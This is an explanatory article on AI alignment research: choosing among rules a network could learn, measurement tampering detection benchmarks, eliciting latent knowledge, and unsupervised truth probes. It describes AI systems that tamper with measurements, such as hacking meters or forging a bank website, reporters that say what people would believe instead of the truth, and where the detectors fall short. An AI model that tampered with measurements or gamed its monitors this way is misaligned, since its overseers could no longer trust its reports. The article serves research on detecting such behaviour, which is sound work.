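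These figures are for labels on randomly chosen examples, and a person can do much better by labelling examples on which the heads disagree. With two heads and two classes, one head must be wrong on any such example, which is why Lee and colleagues sometimes needed only one label. Suppose one of 1,000 heads makes no mistakes, and the person can always find an example that divides the remaining heads evenly. Each label then eliminates half of them, so ten labels are enough.

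No number of labels can select a concept that isn't on the list. The EPFL scores already assume that the best head is chosen, so labelling every target picture would not have raised the 49.4% for DivDis with MoCo-v2. But if the best head is wrong on half of a few hundred random labelled examples, the engineer knows that the list is missing something, though not which learner would supply it.

### One ambiguous rule and 270 networks

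One study shows how much training settings can matter when the alternatives are exact and the task is simple. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of round brackets as true or false. The training labels fitted two rules. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one.

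Every training string either satisfied both rules, like "(()())", or satisfied neither, like "(()". Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the training kind, but their answers to the test strings varied widely.

The number of layers made a large difference. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, and 61 of them followed the counting rule on every test string. Most of the 90 two-layer networks were closer to the nesting rule, typically labelling about 90% of the test strings as it requires, and none followed the counting rule perfectly. Three-layer networks varied the most. All the LSTMs, an older network design, matched the nesting rule on more than 60% of the test strings.

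Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, moved two-layer networks towards nesting, but one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting. Li and colleagues infer that which rule is simpler depends on the architecture. This makes it harder to predict from a concept alone whether it will appear on a list.

Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training strings, sometimes changed a network's score on the test strings by more than 90 points. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, a new seed changed the rule only when the features were equally simple. The two bracket rules may be about equally easy for some of the deeper Transformers. If so, training a few more copies is an easy way to get both. This would not help with one-layer networks, since 90 attempts produced no nesting rule. Li and colleagues did not train their networks to disagree, so a search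 like DivDis might still find the nesting rule in a one-layer network, if such a network can express it.

About a dozen one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, classified a test string as true if it began with an opening bracket. This rule would misclassify half of the false strings in training, but the same networks made almost no mistakes there. They had therefore learned a hybrid, with one way of classifying familiar strings and another for strings on which the two main rules conflict. In the example of the cows and camels in bright and dark pictures, such hybrids were only a theoretical possibility, but here ordinary training produced them. Li and colleagues think the first-bracket rule was left over from an early stage of training. None of the networks trained with weight decay ended up using it.

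Li and colleagues mainly wanted to predict how the networks would answer the test strings by looking inside them as they processed ordinary strings. In some networks, though none with only one layer, part of the attention mechanism, which controls how much each position in the string contributes, tracked how deeply the brackets were nested. These networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the test strings, even when compared with networks of the same depth and weight decay. An engineer could use such a sign to choose a candidate without any target labels. But the sign does not necessarily cause the behaviour, since some of these networks followed the nesting rule more closely after Li and colleagues replaced all attention with a uniform pattern.

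## Tampered measurements

Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements of an outcome so that it looks good when it isn't. For example, an AI system in charge of a power plant could hack the electricity meters instead of generating electricity, as described in *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post by a team from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four data sets for testing ways to detect tampering. Two years later, Daniels and colleagues tried ACE and DivDis on two of them, which is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the proposal on an alignment problem.

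Each data set has a trusted part and an untrusted part. In the trusted part, people understand what the system did well enough to rule out tampering, so every measurement matches the true outcome. The untrusted part is harder and includes some tampering, but nobody knows which examples are affected. In the terms used for cows and camels, the trusted examples are the source data and the untrusted ones are the target data. The intended concept is whether the outcome is good, and the spurious feature is whether all the measurements are positive. The two always match in the trusted data. Roger and colleagues divide the untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive into real positives, where the outcome is good, and fake positives, where it is bad.

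### A diamond in a vault

The simplest data set adapts a thought experiment about a guarded diamond. Each example is a short Python program that creates a vault, which is a list containing a Diamond object, and then runs some code written for a "protector" and a "robber". Three measurements then check whether the shiniest item in the vault has a shine of 5, whether the hardest has a hardness of 5, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The detector reads the code but not the measurement results.

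In one fake positive, the protector replaces the shine function with one that always returns 5, puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list, and rewrites the description to always mention a diamond. The robber takes the last item, which is the diamond. Only the rock remains, yet all three measurements are positive. In a real positive that looks rather similar, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, the robber takes the glass, and the diamond stays.

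Roger and colleagues generated these programs from 29 easy and 76 hard templates for actions. The trusted programs use only the easy templates, which never make the measurements positive when the diamond is gone. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three negative measurements, and 15% have both positive and negative measurements.

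The second data set that Daniels and colleagues used contains stories written by GPT-4, in which an AI system plans how to reach a profit target. In some stories, it plans to forge a bank website and fake the transactions instead of reaching the target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. GPT-4 also supplies the true outcome by answering whether the account really holds the money.

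### How well ACE did

The score for a detector is its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Here it has a simple meaning. If s(x) is the score the detector gives to example x, then

AUROC = P( s(real) > s(fake) ),

the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For instance, if three real positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two fakes score 0.6 and 0.1, the real one is higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

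An AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but rejecting fakes requires one. Roger and colleagues modelled the scores on the diamond task as two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives. They set a cut-off meant to let through 5% of the fakes, and their two best detectors let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

Their best method overall, called probing for evidence of tampering, requires several measurements. They first train a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They then train a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements conflict. Conflicting measurements suggest that tampering partly failed, as when someone hacks only one of two cameras and the footage no longer matches. The researchers hope the probe will also respond to tampering that falsified every measurement.

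Daniels and colleagues used two small language models, CodeGen-350M (about 350 million parameters) for the diamond task and Pythia-1B (about one billion) for the stories. Over eight random seeds, probing for evidence of tampering did best on both tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories. ACE came within 1% of it on diamonds. On the stories, ACE clearly beat the two simple baselines, which were a probe trained on the trusted data and the model's own prediction that all the measurements would be positive. DivDis also beat the baselines on both tasks but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

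The baselines were easy to beat on the stories. In the original tests, some probes trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked the fakes above the real successes. The small gap on diamonds also calls for some caution. Daniels and colleagues got 0.985 and 0.961 from a method that had scored 0.95 and 0.86 in the original paper. They suspect that small differences in how they trained the measurement predictor explain the higher scores, and they warn against comparing figures between the two papers.

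They emphasise that ACE did this without using the untrusted measurements, so it could be useful against a system that never leaves traces of a failed attempt and so produces no conflicting measurements to train a probe on. The test only partly supports this. They describe every method in the benchmark as building on the measurement predictor, so ACE's network had probably learned from the untrusted measurements before ACE's own training, which did not use them. The untrusted data also contained plenty of failed attempts.

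### Why no labels were needed to choose a head

With two features, there are normally four combinations of values and four rules that fit the labels. Tampering removes one of the combinations, because a good outcome almost always makes all the measurements positive:

| True outcome | All measurements positive? | In trusted data? | In untrusted data? | Measurement rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
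| good | yes | yes | yes | good | good |
| bad | no | yes | yes | bad | bad |
| bad | yes | no | yes | good | bad |
| good | no | no | almost never | bad | good |

Without the last row, only the fake positives lack a trusted label, so only two rules fit, one that calls the fakes good and one that calls them bad. Two heads can cover both rules, and the head that calls the fakes bad must be the one that follows the true outcome. An engineer can therefore pick the intended head without another label, whereas when two heads disagree about a cow on sand, the engineer needs a label to know which one follows the animal.

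Daniels and colleagues trained with only one of ACE's two disagreement groups, the one in which the measurement head answers "good" and the other head answers "bad". The engineer therefore knows before training which head is the intended one. The bound of 0.1 on the mix rate also happened to suit the data, since about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives. An engineer monitoring a real system would have to guess that percentage.

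Their stated reason for using one group is that the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, but this isn't quite true of the data. The diamond training set includes programs in which someone has tampered with a measurement although the diamond is still there, and some stories include outsiders who try to make a successful AI system look like a failure. The diamond programs do no harm because their measurements are still positive, but the stories can fall in the last row of the table. ACE's loss still doesn't penalize the correct heads in those cases, but it doesn't help them classify those examples either. The AUROC excludes these examples because it is calculated only on those with positive measurements.

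### What the stricter head may have learned

The table treats the three measurements as a single feature. If they are treated separately, other pairs of heads can also satisfy ACE's loss. One head could answer "good" if any measurement is positive, and the other only if all three are. Both fit the trusted data perfectly, and they disagree in the required direction on the 15% of untrusted programs with mixed measurements, which is above the 10% minimum. But the stricter head accepts every fake positive, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. ACE's high score shows that training did not produce this pair, though the loss does not rule it out.

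A more plausible alternative is a head that responds to anything unfamiliar. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the untrusted examples differ from the trusted ones in more than tampering. In the stories, for example, GPT-4 wrote all the trusted plans in very simple English. A head could therefore reject plans written in a more complicated style, whether or not they involve fraud.

A head that only detects strangeness might still get a good score. Roger and colleagues tested a "dirtiness" probe that learns only to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, with no information about which untrusted ones are fake. On the diamond task with CodeGen-350M, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, while probing for evidence of tampering reached 0.93 in the same test. Fake positives are apparently stranger than real ones, so a probe that detects strangeness catches most of them. A high AUROC for ACE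 is therefore good evidence that its stricter head can find these fakes, but weaker evidence that the head represents whether the diamond is there.

The test set also can't separate two versions of the intended concept, "the diamond is in the vault" and "nobody tampered with the measurements". They differ when someone tampers but the diamond stays. Roger and colleagues left programs where this happens out of the validation data, because either kind of detector would remove the incentive to tamper. That is sensible for their purpose, but detectors for two quite different concepts could get the same score.

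In another test, they replaced the Python keywords and symbols with random letters, and the results hardly changed. They take this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns in the data that don't depend on knowing Python. But the detectors did about equally well on programs that used hard templates missing from the training data, so the detectors had not simply memorised the templates.

### Several proxies, or no tampering to learn from

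The one-sided structure helps even with more measurements, at least on paper. Suppose there are k measurements, all of which are positive whenever the outcome is good, and any combination of which can occur when it is bad. The trusted labels cover the good outcome and the bad outcome with every measurement negative. That leaves 2ᵏ − 1 combinations without a label, and

N = 2^(2ᵏ − 1)

rules that fit. This gives 2 rules for one measurement and 128 for three. Only one of the 128 answers "bad" to all seven unlabelled combinations, and this is the intended rule. An engineer could therefore look for the strictest head on the list. But a real search can find heads that are too strict, like one that rejects every unfamiliar success, and then strictness no longer identifies the right one.

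The method stops working altogether when proxies give both false positives and false negatives. Suppose the robber can fool a camera, and a weight sensor sometimes reports an empty vault by mistake. Some successes will have a negative measurement, so heads will disagree in both directions, and choosing between them will require labels again.

Even a perfectly one-sided structure is not enough if the model can't work out the true outcome. Roger and colleagues' function correctness data set contains programs with five to ten test cases each. A fake positive is a program that passes all its tests but is still wrong. Of the four data sets, this one is the closest to a problem engineers are likely to face, and none of the methods in the original paper did better on it than the simplest baselines. The models were poor at predicting both the test results and whether the programs were correct. Daniels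 and colleagues did not try ACE on this data set.

One reader of *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* doubted that anyone could build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. This objection seems fair for honesty in particular. One can measure a diamond's hardness and shine separately, but it is hard to name three independent measurements that would all be positive whenever a speaker is honest.

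If the unlabelled data contain no successful tampering, the intended rule and the measurement rule count as one entry on the list. Any positive bound is then too high, and ACE might train the stricter head to reject real successes. Roger and colleagues think examples of failed tampering are also likely to be scarce in practice, because a system trained to get good measurements has an incentive not to leave such evidence. They suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the system to tamper in a safer environment and collecting examples of what it does. They also note that their data are fixed, so they did not test a system that was learning to evade the detector.

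### Results on larger models

Nobody seems to have rerun the 2023 benchmark on much larger models as of October 2026, but related experiments give some idea of what to expect. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods that get a model to judge what is true with either no labels or labels only on easier tasks. In one test, Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had to tell malicious computer scripts from safe ones. The unlabelled training scripts were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the 100% safe set is the case with no tampering to learn from. No method was reliable across this and their other stress tests. Combining several predictors, in the hope that at least one had found the right concept, helped only partly.

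In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used a model's internal features to flag examples that differed substantially from its training data, an approach closer to the dirtiness probe. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

Detectors do better when the evidence is clearly visible. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the intended task), tested six language models as detectors, and the best three had AUROCs of about 0.96. The stronger models detected reward tampering almost perfectly and did worst on a small set of cases in which a system exploited its environment. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) instead uses a monitor that reads the activations of models with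 7 to 8 billion parameters, and checks it against GPT-4o's judgement of the finished answers.

That check assumes that GPT-4o can recognise a hack by reading the answer. Roger and colleagues concede that asking a capable model would also solve some of their own data sets, and GPT-4 supplied the true outcomes for the stories. They expect this approach to fail when a model can learn more than a person can from the raw record of a system's actions, because its answer will then likely match what people would believe about the diamond.

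## A reporter that tells the truth or says what humans would believe

Roger and colleagues based their diamond programs on a thought experiment about a system that nobody could check by reading code. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building with too many sensors and moving parts for a person to run. Its owners see the diamond inside only through a camera. An AI system runs the building using a predictor, a network that takes recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

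The footage can look good even if the diamond is gone. A sequence of actions might let in a thief, who hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to work out that the picture will be there. The network then contains a fact that the video doesn't show and that would change the owners' minds. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting such facts out "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. They chose a diamond because its location is a plain fact about the world, and they set aside the harder problem of defining honesty.

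The obvious approach is to add a second head to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases they fully understand, such as ones where a weak AI system ran the vault and any tampering was easy to spot. They hope it will also answer correctly when a stronger system does something they can't follow.

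### Two reporters that fit the same labels

At least two rules fit these labels. The direct translator converts the predictor's description of the world into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the predicted footage and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would conclude.

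Let z be the predictor's internal state for some plan, and let v(z) be the part of it that describes the footage and the actions. Write T(z) for the translator's answer and H(v) for the conclusion a person would draw from v. The simulator's answer is H(v(z)). If people label only cases they understand, then in training

label = H(v(z)) = T(z),

and both reporters have a loss of zero. When the thief hangs up a convincing picture, T(z) is "no" and H(v(z)) is "yes".

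When two heads disagree about a cow on sand, a person can look at the picture and see which one is right. But a person who watches the vault's footage and answers the question will, by definition, answer H(v), so labelling an example on which the two reporters disagree would always select the simulator.

Mistakes in the training labels also favour the simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only if a person is confident that another is better, and finding ways to train on fewer examples. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable.

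Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn both difficulties into theorems. They define an answer y to a question about a variable Y as honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world:

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes) for every other value y′.

Their first theorem shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes when marking the training answers, any agent that scores as well as possible in every situation will give the evaluator's answers rather than honest ones. The second shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any optimal agent over another may produce the simulator.

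The second theorem gives no probability for this outcome and doesn't cover methods that prefer some optimal agents to others, for example based on the agents' internal workings. It also doesn't rule out a list of heads, since a method could return both the honest agent and the simulator without contradicting it. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution to ELK. They also assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the main reason the translator might be hard to learn.

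Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* suggests that, with perfect labels, whether training produces a translator or a simulator may depend on inscrutable reasons or a coin flip. If the coin is fair, a list of ten independently trained reporters would include at least one translator with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 99.9%. But if the simulator is easier to learn, simplicity bias may make all ten simulators.

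### Why the honest rule may be longer or slower

Adding a complexity penalty to the training loss may not favor the translator over the simulator. The penalty would help if the translator were shorter, which seems plausible because the translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while the simulator needs a complete model of how people understand the world. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's grows with the distance between human concepts and the predictor's. If the predictor works with atoms or physical fields, counting the people in a room could require a very long function.

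Their most precise example uses the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. To report whether this object is present, the translator has to store its exact pattern of cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator needs only the human rules for how objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. An irregular pattern on a 100 by 100 grid takes 10,000 bits to write down, but the rule "moves diagonally" is the same length for a pattern of any size.

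Another option is to penalise computing time. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator might look up a result. However, if the predictor's model has 10¹³ parts, collecting the relevant ones could take longer than simulating a person. Some human reasoning, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, would be extremely slow to simulate perfectly, but both reporters might fail on a question that hard. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this than about a complexity penalty, because the translator might still be faster on a carefully designed set of demanding questions.

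The translator can also answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, while the simulator normally has to wait for the final footage. One could therefore penalise a reporter for using results that come late in the predictor's computation. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that the thief will take it. A reporter can then save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is.

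In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, held a contest for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Some would penalise a reporter if its internal workings helped another program predict human behaviour, since a reporter that simulates people must contain a model of them. *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a scrambled simulator that gives the same answers but whose parts no other program can easily reuse. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled simulator can be simpler than the translator.

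A translator works with only one predictor because it relies on where that predictor stores each fact. A simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage, so Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers if it is the wrong one. This check needs little extra code if the predictor is simple to describe, such as one that applies a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms.

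Christiano and colleagues' last proposal is to compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose some harmless-looking action makes it 49% likely that someone corrupts the camera and 1% likely that the vault protects the diamond. The footage looks fine about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the action does would consider both explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports a 25% chance of each and almost no chance of both. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. A person could notice and penalise this pattern. A dishonest reporter might learn to add correlations that hide it, although they call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

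Each of these counterexamples describes a possible predictor for which a penalty would fail. That is enough to reject the penalty as a complete solution, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor works internally. But the counterexamples don't show that the translator is longer or slower in practice, so a penalty might still work for a particular predictor.

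### How far down a list the translator could come

The effect of a longer rule on a list can be worked out with a calculation that Christiano and colleagues don't make. Write every possible reporter as a program in binary digits, and list the programs in order of length. There are 2ˡ strings of l bits, so the number with at most L bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^L = 2^(L+1) − 1.

Suppose the shortest simulator is L bits long and the shortest translator is 20 bits longer. The simulator's place in the list is between 2^L and 2^(L+1) − 1, and the translator's is between 2^(L+20) and 2^(L+21) − 1. The translator therefore comes between about half a million and two million times as far down the list. The 20-bit difference is small, less than the 24 bits that three letters of ordinary computer text take up.

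Training labels rule out most of the programs. A program whose answers are unrelated to the diamond has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching n yes-or-no labels, so only about one such program in 10³⁰ matches 100 labels. But when the simulator and the translator agree on every labelled case, the labels rule out neither, no matter how many labels there are.

Variations on the simulator survive too. One can add a clause of s bits that changes its answers only in cases nobody has labelled. There are at most 2ˢ such clauses of each length, so the number of versions of the simulator that are shorter than the translator, including the original, is at most

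1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575.

This is an upper limit, because many clauses would have no effect or the same effect as another clause. Christiano and colleagues set aside rules like "answer correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case say 'banana'", because they expect ordinary regularisation to deal with them. A preference for short programs ranks the plain translator ahead of its own "banana" version, but it could still rank a "banana" version of the simulator ahead of the translator.

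As with a long list of heads, choosing among a million programs would take few labels, perhaps 20 well-chosen ones. The difficulty is finding someone who knows the correct answers when the footage is misleading.

This is the worst case for a blind search that tries programs one by one. Gradient training on a pretrained network instead adjusts existing weights in small steps, so the rule it finds depends heavily on the features the network already has. In the bracket experiments by Li and colleagues, changing the number of layers was enough to change which of two rules most networks learned. Christiano and colleagues say it is "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent would find. The 20-bit difference is also an assumption, since nobody has measured either program.

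### A translator as a short pointer

The translator may not need to be long, because the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer the question. If one internal value records whether the diamond is in the room, the translator only has to read that value. Specifying one value out of a billion takes log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits.

A computer could even test every value. Suppose each value can be read as yes or no, and people have labelled 50 varied cases. An unrelated value matches all 50 labels with a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so even among a billion values, the chance that any unrelated one matches them all is only about one in a million. The remaining values would be connected with the diamond in some way. One might record where it is, another whether it appears in the footage, and another what people will believe. That list could be short enough for a person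 to examine.

Christiano and colleagues agree that the problem is relatively easy when a single neuron contains the answer. But they point out that a good predictor must already have a model of human behaviour, which the simulator could reuse. A pointer to "people will believe the diamond is safe" might then be as short as a pointer to "the diamond is safe". This is much less of a problem for a list than for a method that has to return one reporter, because two rules of about the same length have a good chance of both appearing on the list.

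The pointer gets longer if the predictor spreads the concept across many values. Suppose the reporter needs a weighted combination of 1,000 values out of a billion. At 30 bits to identify each value and 8 bits for its weight, the description takes about 38,000 bits, though a more efficient code could shorten it somewhat. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the contest announcement, lists arbitrarily severe mismatches between human concepts and the predictor's as one of the features that make ELK hard. In Christiano and colleagues' worst case, describing the translation takes more information than describing the predictor.

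One group of contest entries tried to keep the translation short by starting with a weak predictor, whose concepts might be close to human ones, then strengthening it gradually and making a small correction to the reporter at each step. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might begin to use an entirely new way of predicting the world alongside the old one. Adding a simulator for the new part could be easier than extending the translator, and the reporter would then be honest about some facts but not others.

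Armstrong's model splintering starts from an easier position. Christiano and colleagues call it "the other half" of the translation problem because it assumes a partial translation already good enough to locate a diamond. Whether today's language models provide such a starting point is an empirical question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites probe studies, among other evidence, to suggest that models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably.

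The usefulness of even a perfect pointer depends on the fact it points to. *Is ELK enough?* describes predictors for which a direct translator would answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" regardless of where the diamond was, even though the plan contained enough information to find it.

### What heads trained to disagree would need

To use DivDis or ACE on the SmartVault, an engineer would need unlabelled cases where the translator and the simulator give different answers. These may be easy to generate, because the predictor can process a plan that nobody carries out. But to set ACE's bound, the engineer would again have to guess how many of the plans involve undetectable tampering.

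A person would also need a way to judge at least one of these cases without relying on the footage, such as carrying out one plan in a test vault and then opening the door. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault and try to fool an observer. If the operator exploits a weakness in the camera's software that the observer doesn't think of, the observer may conclude that nothing happened. The operator's label then counts against a reporter that simulates the observer.

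But it doesn't count against a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues also consider people with better and better AI assistance, and each time they find a reporter that simulates those people. Better labellers still help, because they reduce the number of cases in which the simulator and the translator differ. The two still differ in cases that even the best labeller doesn't understand, and those may be the most dangerous.

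*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models. An external model writes the training data for an honest persona. It sees both a biased and an unbiased system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) and knows which one produced each answer. A rule that imitates someone who sees only the answers wouldn't fit this data, because that person couldn't have produced it, but a rule that imitates someone who also knows the prompts still could.

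Researchers have also tried to extrapolate beyond the best available evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a language model under different qualities of oversight, so that users can later ask it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. In its contest, the Alignment Research Center had considered a related idea that gives each training label a number for the quality of the evaluator. The Center objected that a model may learn how the labels were produced at each level of quality, and then behave badly at a level that no real evaluator could have reached.

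Christiano and colleagues also recommend a list for anyone who has to deal with a powerful system at short notice. They would train many reporters with different data, penalties and architectures, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They reason that if a reporter does well in training and then fails, it will most likely fail by saying what people would believe. An alarming answer that a person wouldn't have given therefore deserves attention, even if it comes from one reporter and all the others disagree. Nobody has to label the case to choose a head, much as an engineer could pick the stricter head in the tampering tests. According to the Alignment Research Center, including even one direct translator in the ensemble would provide most of the value.

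Getting a truthful reporter onto the list is still difficult. One contest proposal was to show each reporter a different random part of the predictor's internal state, in the hope that some parts would contain enough information to translate but not enough to simulate a person. But if simulators need far fewer values than translators, nearly every part that allows translation will also allow simulation. Other entrants proposed keeping the reporters that agree with most of the others, but this would favour simulators if they were in the majority.

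The rule of trusting any alarm also works badly with heads trained to disagree. Christiano and colleagues warn that the rule fails if training rewards reporters for saying alarming things or for being different for its own sake. DivDis and ACE reward heads for being different, so someone would have to investigate an alarm before trusting it. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If each head wrongly reports tampering in 1% of safe plans, independently of the others, 20 heads will raise at least one false alarm for about 18% of safe plans, and 1,000 heads will do so for almost all of them.

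## Searching a language model for truth without labels

An honest reporter could be short if a model already recorded whether each statement was true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a record without using labels, because a method trained on people's answers can learn to copy their mistakes.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

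Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) starts with yes-or-no questions. The researchers add each answer to the question to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One statement in each pair is true and the other is false. A language model processes both, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network computes for each statement. They then train a probe on those numbers without changing the model.

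A probe could easily tell the two statements apart by their last word. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" statements and subtract the average from each of them. They do the same for the "No" statements. The probe then gives each statement x a score between 0 and 1,

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where φ(x) stands for the adjusted activations, θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a pair x⁺ ("Yes") and x⁻ ("No"), the loss is

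L = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two scores sum to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by scoring every statement 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the two scores is close to zero.

Truth satisfies both conditions, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to do so. The topic of a question, for example, is the same in both statements. A probe that scored statements by topic alone would give both the same score, which the loss would penalise.

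The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that scores every true statement 0 and every false one 1 also has a perfect loss. For their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set. They also describe how conjunctions could settle this without labels, since "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model that had already trained on nine of the data sets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct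 questions and the probe.

Another test gave the models several wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS can find something other than what the model is about to say. But the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

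### A perfect score for any feature

A year later, a team at Google proved that the loss is not specific to truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), the first theorem says that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe has a loss of zero and sorts the questions into exactly those groups. Suppose someone adds the word "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of both statements in each pair. The table gives the scores of two probes:

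| Question | Correct answer | Added word | Truth probe: "Yes", "No" | Word probe: "Yes", "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | no | shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes give one statement in every pair a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, so both have a loss of zero. The word probe gives the 1 to the "Yes" statement after "banana" and to the "No" statement after "shed". A probe that only detected "banana" would give both statements in a pair the same score. A probe with a single direction can separate the statements this way only if the activations already represent that combination of word and answer.

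With n questions, there are 2ⁿ such divisions, or 16 for the four questions in the table, and all have a perfect loss. The source labels in the cows and camels example eliminated most rules, but CCS has no labels, so its loss eliminates none of these divisions.

The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe scores a pair 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is just as far from 1. The original confidence term treats the two pairs slightly differently, but Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that rewards scores near 1 as much as scores near 0. Subtracting the scores from 1 can therefore reverse a probe's answers to any set of questions without changing its loss.

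The theorems do not show that training will find these probes, or that a probe with one direction can express them. With little data, though, such a probe can express nearly all of them. Suppose 600 questions give 1,200 statements, each with 4,096 activations. If the only linear dependencies among the statements' activations come from subtracting the averages, every pattern of confident answers to the 600 questions, except all "yes" or all "no", has a direction that produces it. Most of these directions would be useless on new questions. Which one training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, and the loss gives no reason to expect that to be truth.

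### An inserted word and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and on two versions of T5 with about 11 billion. They compared CCS with PCA, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and with k-means, which sorts the data into clusters. They trained each method from 50 random starts.

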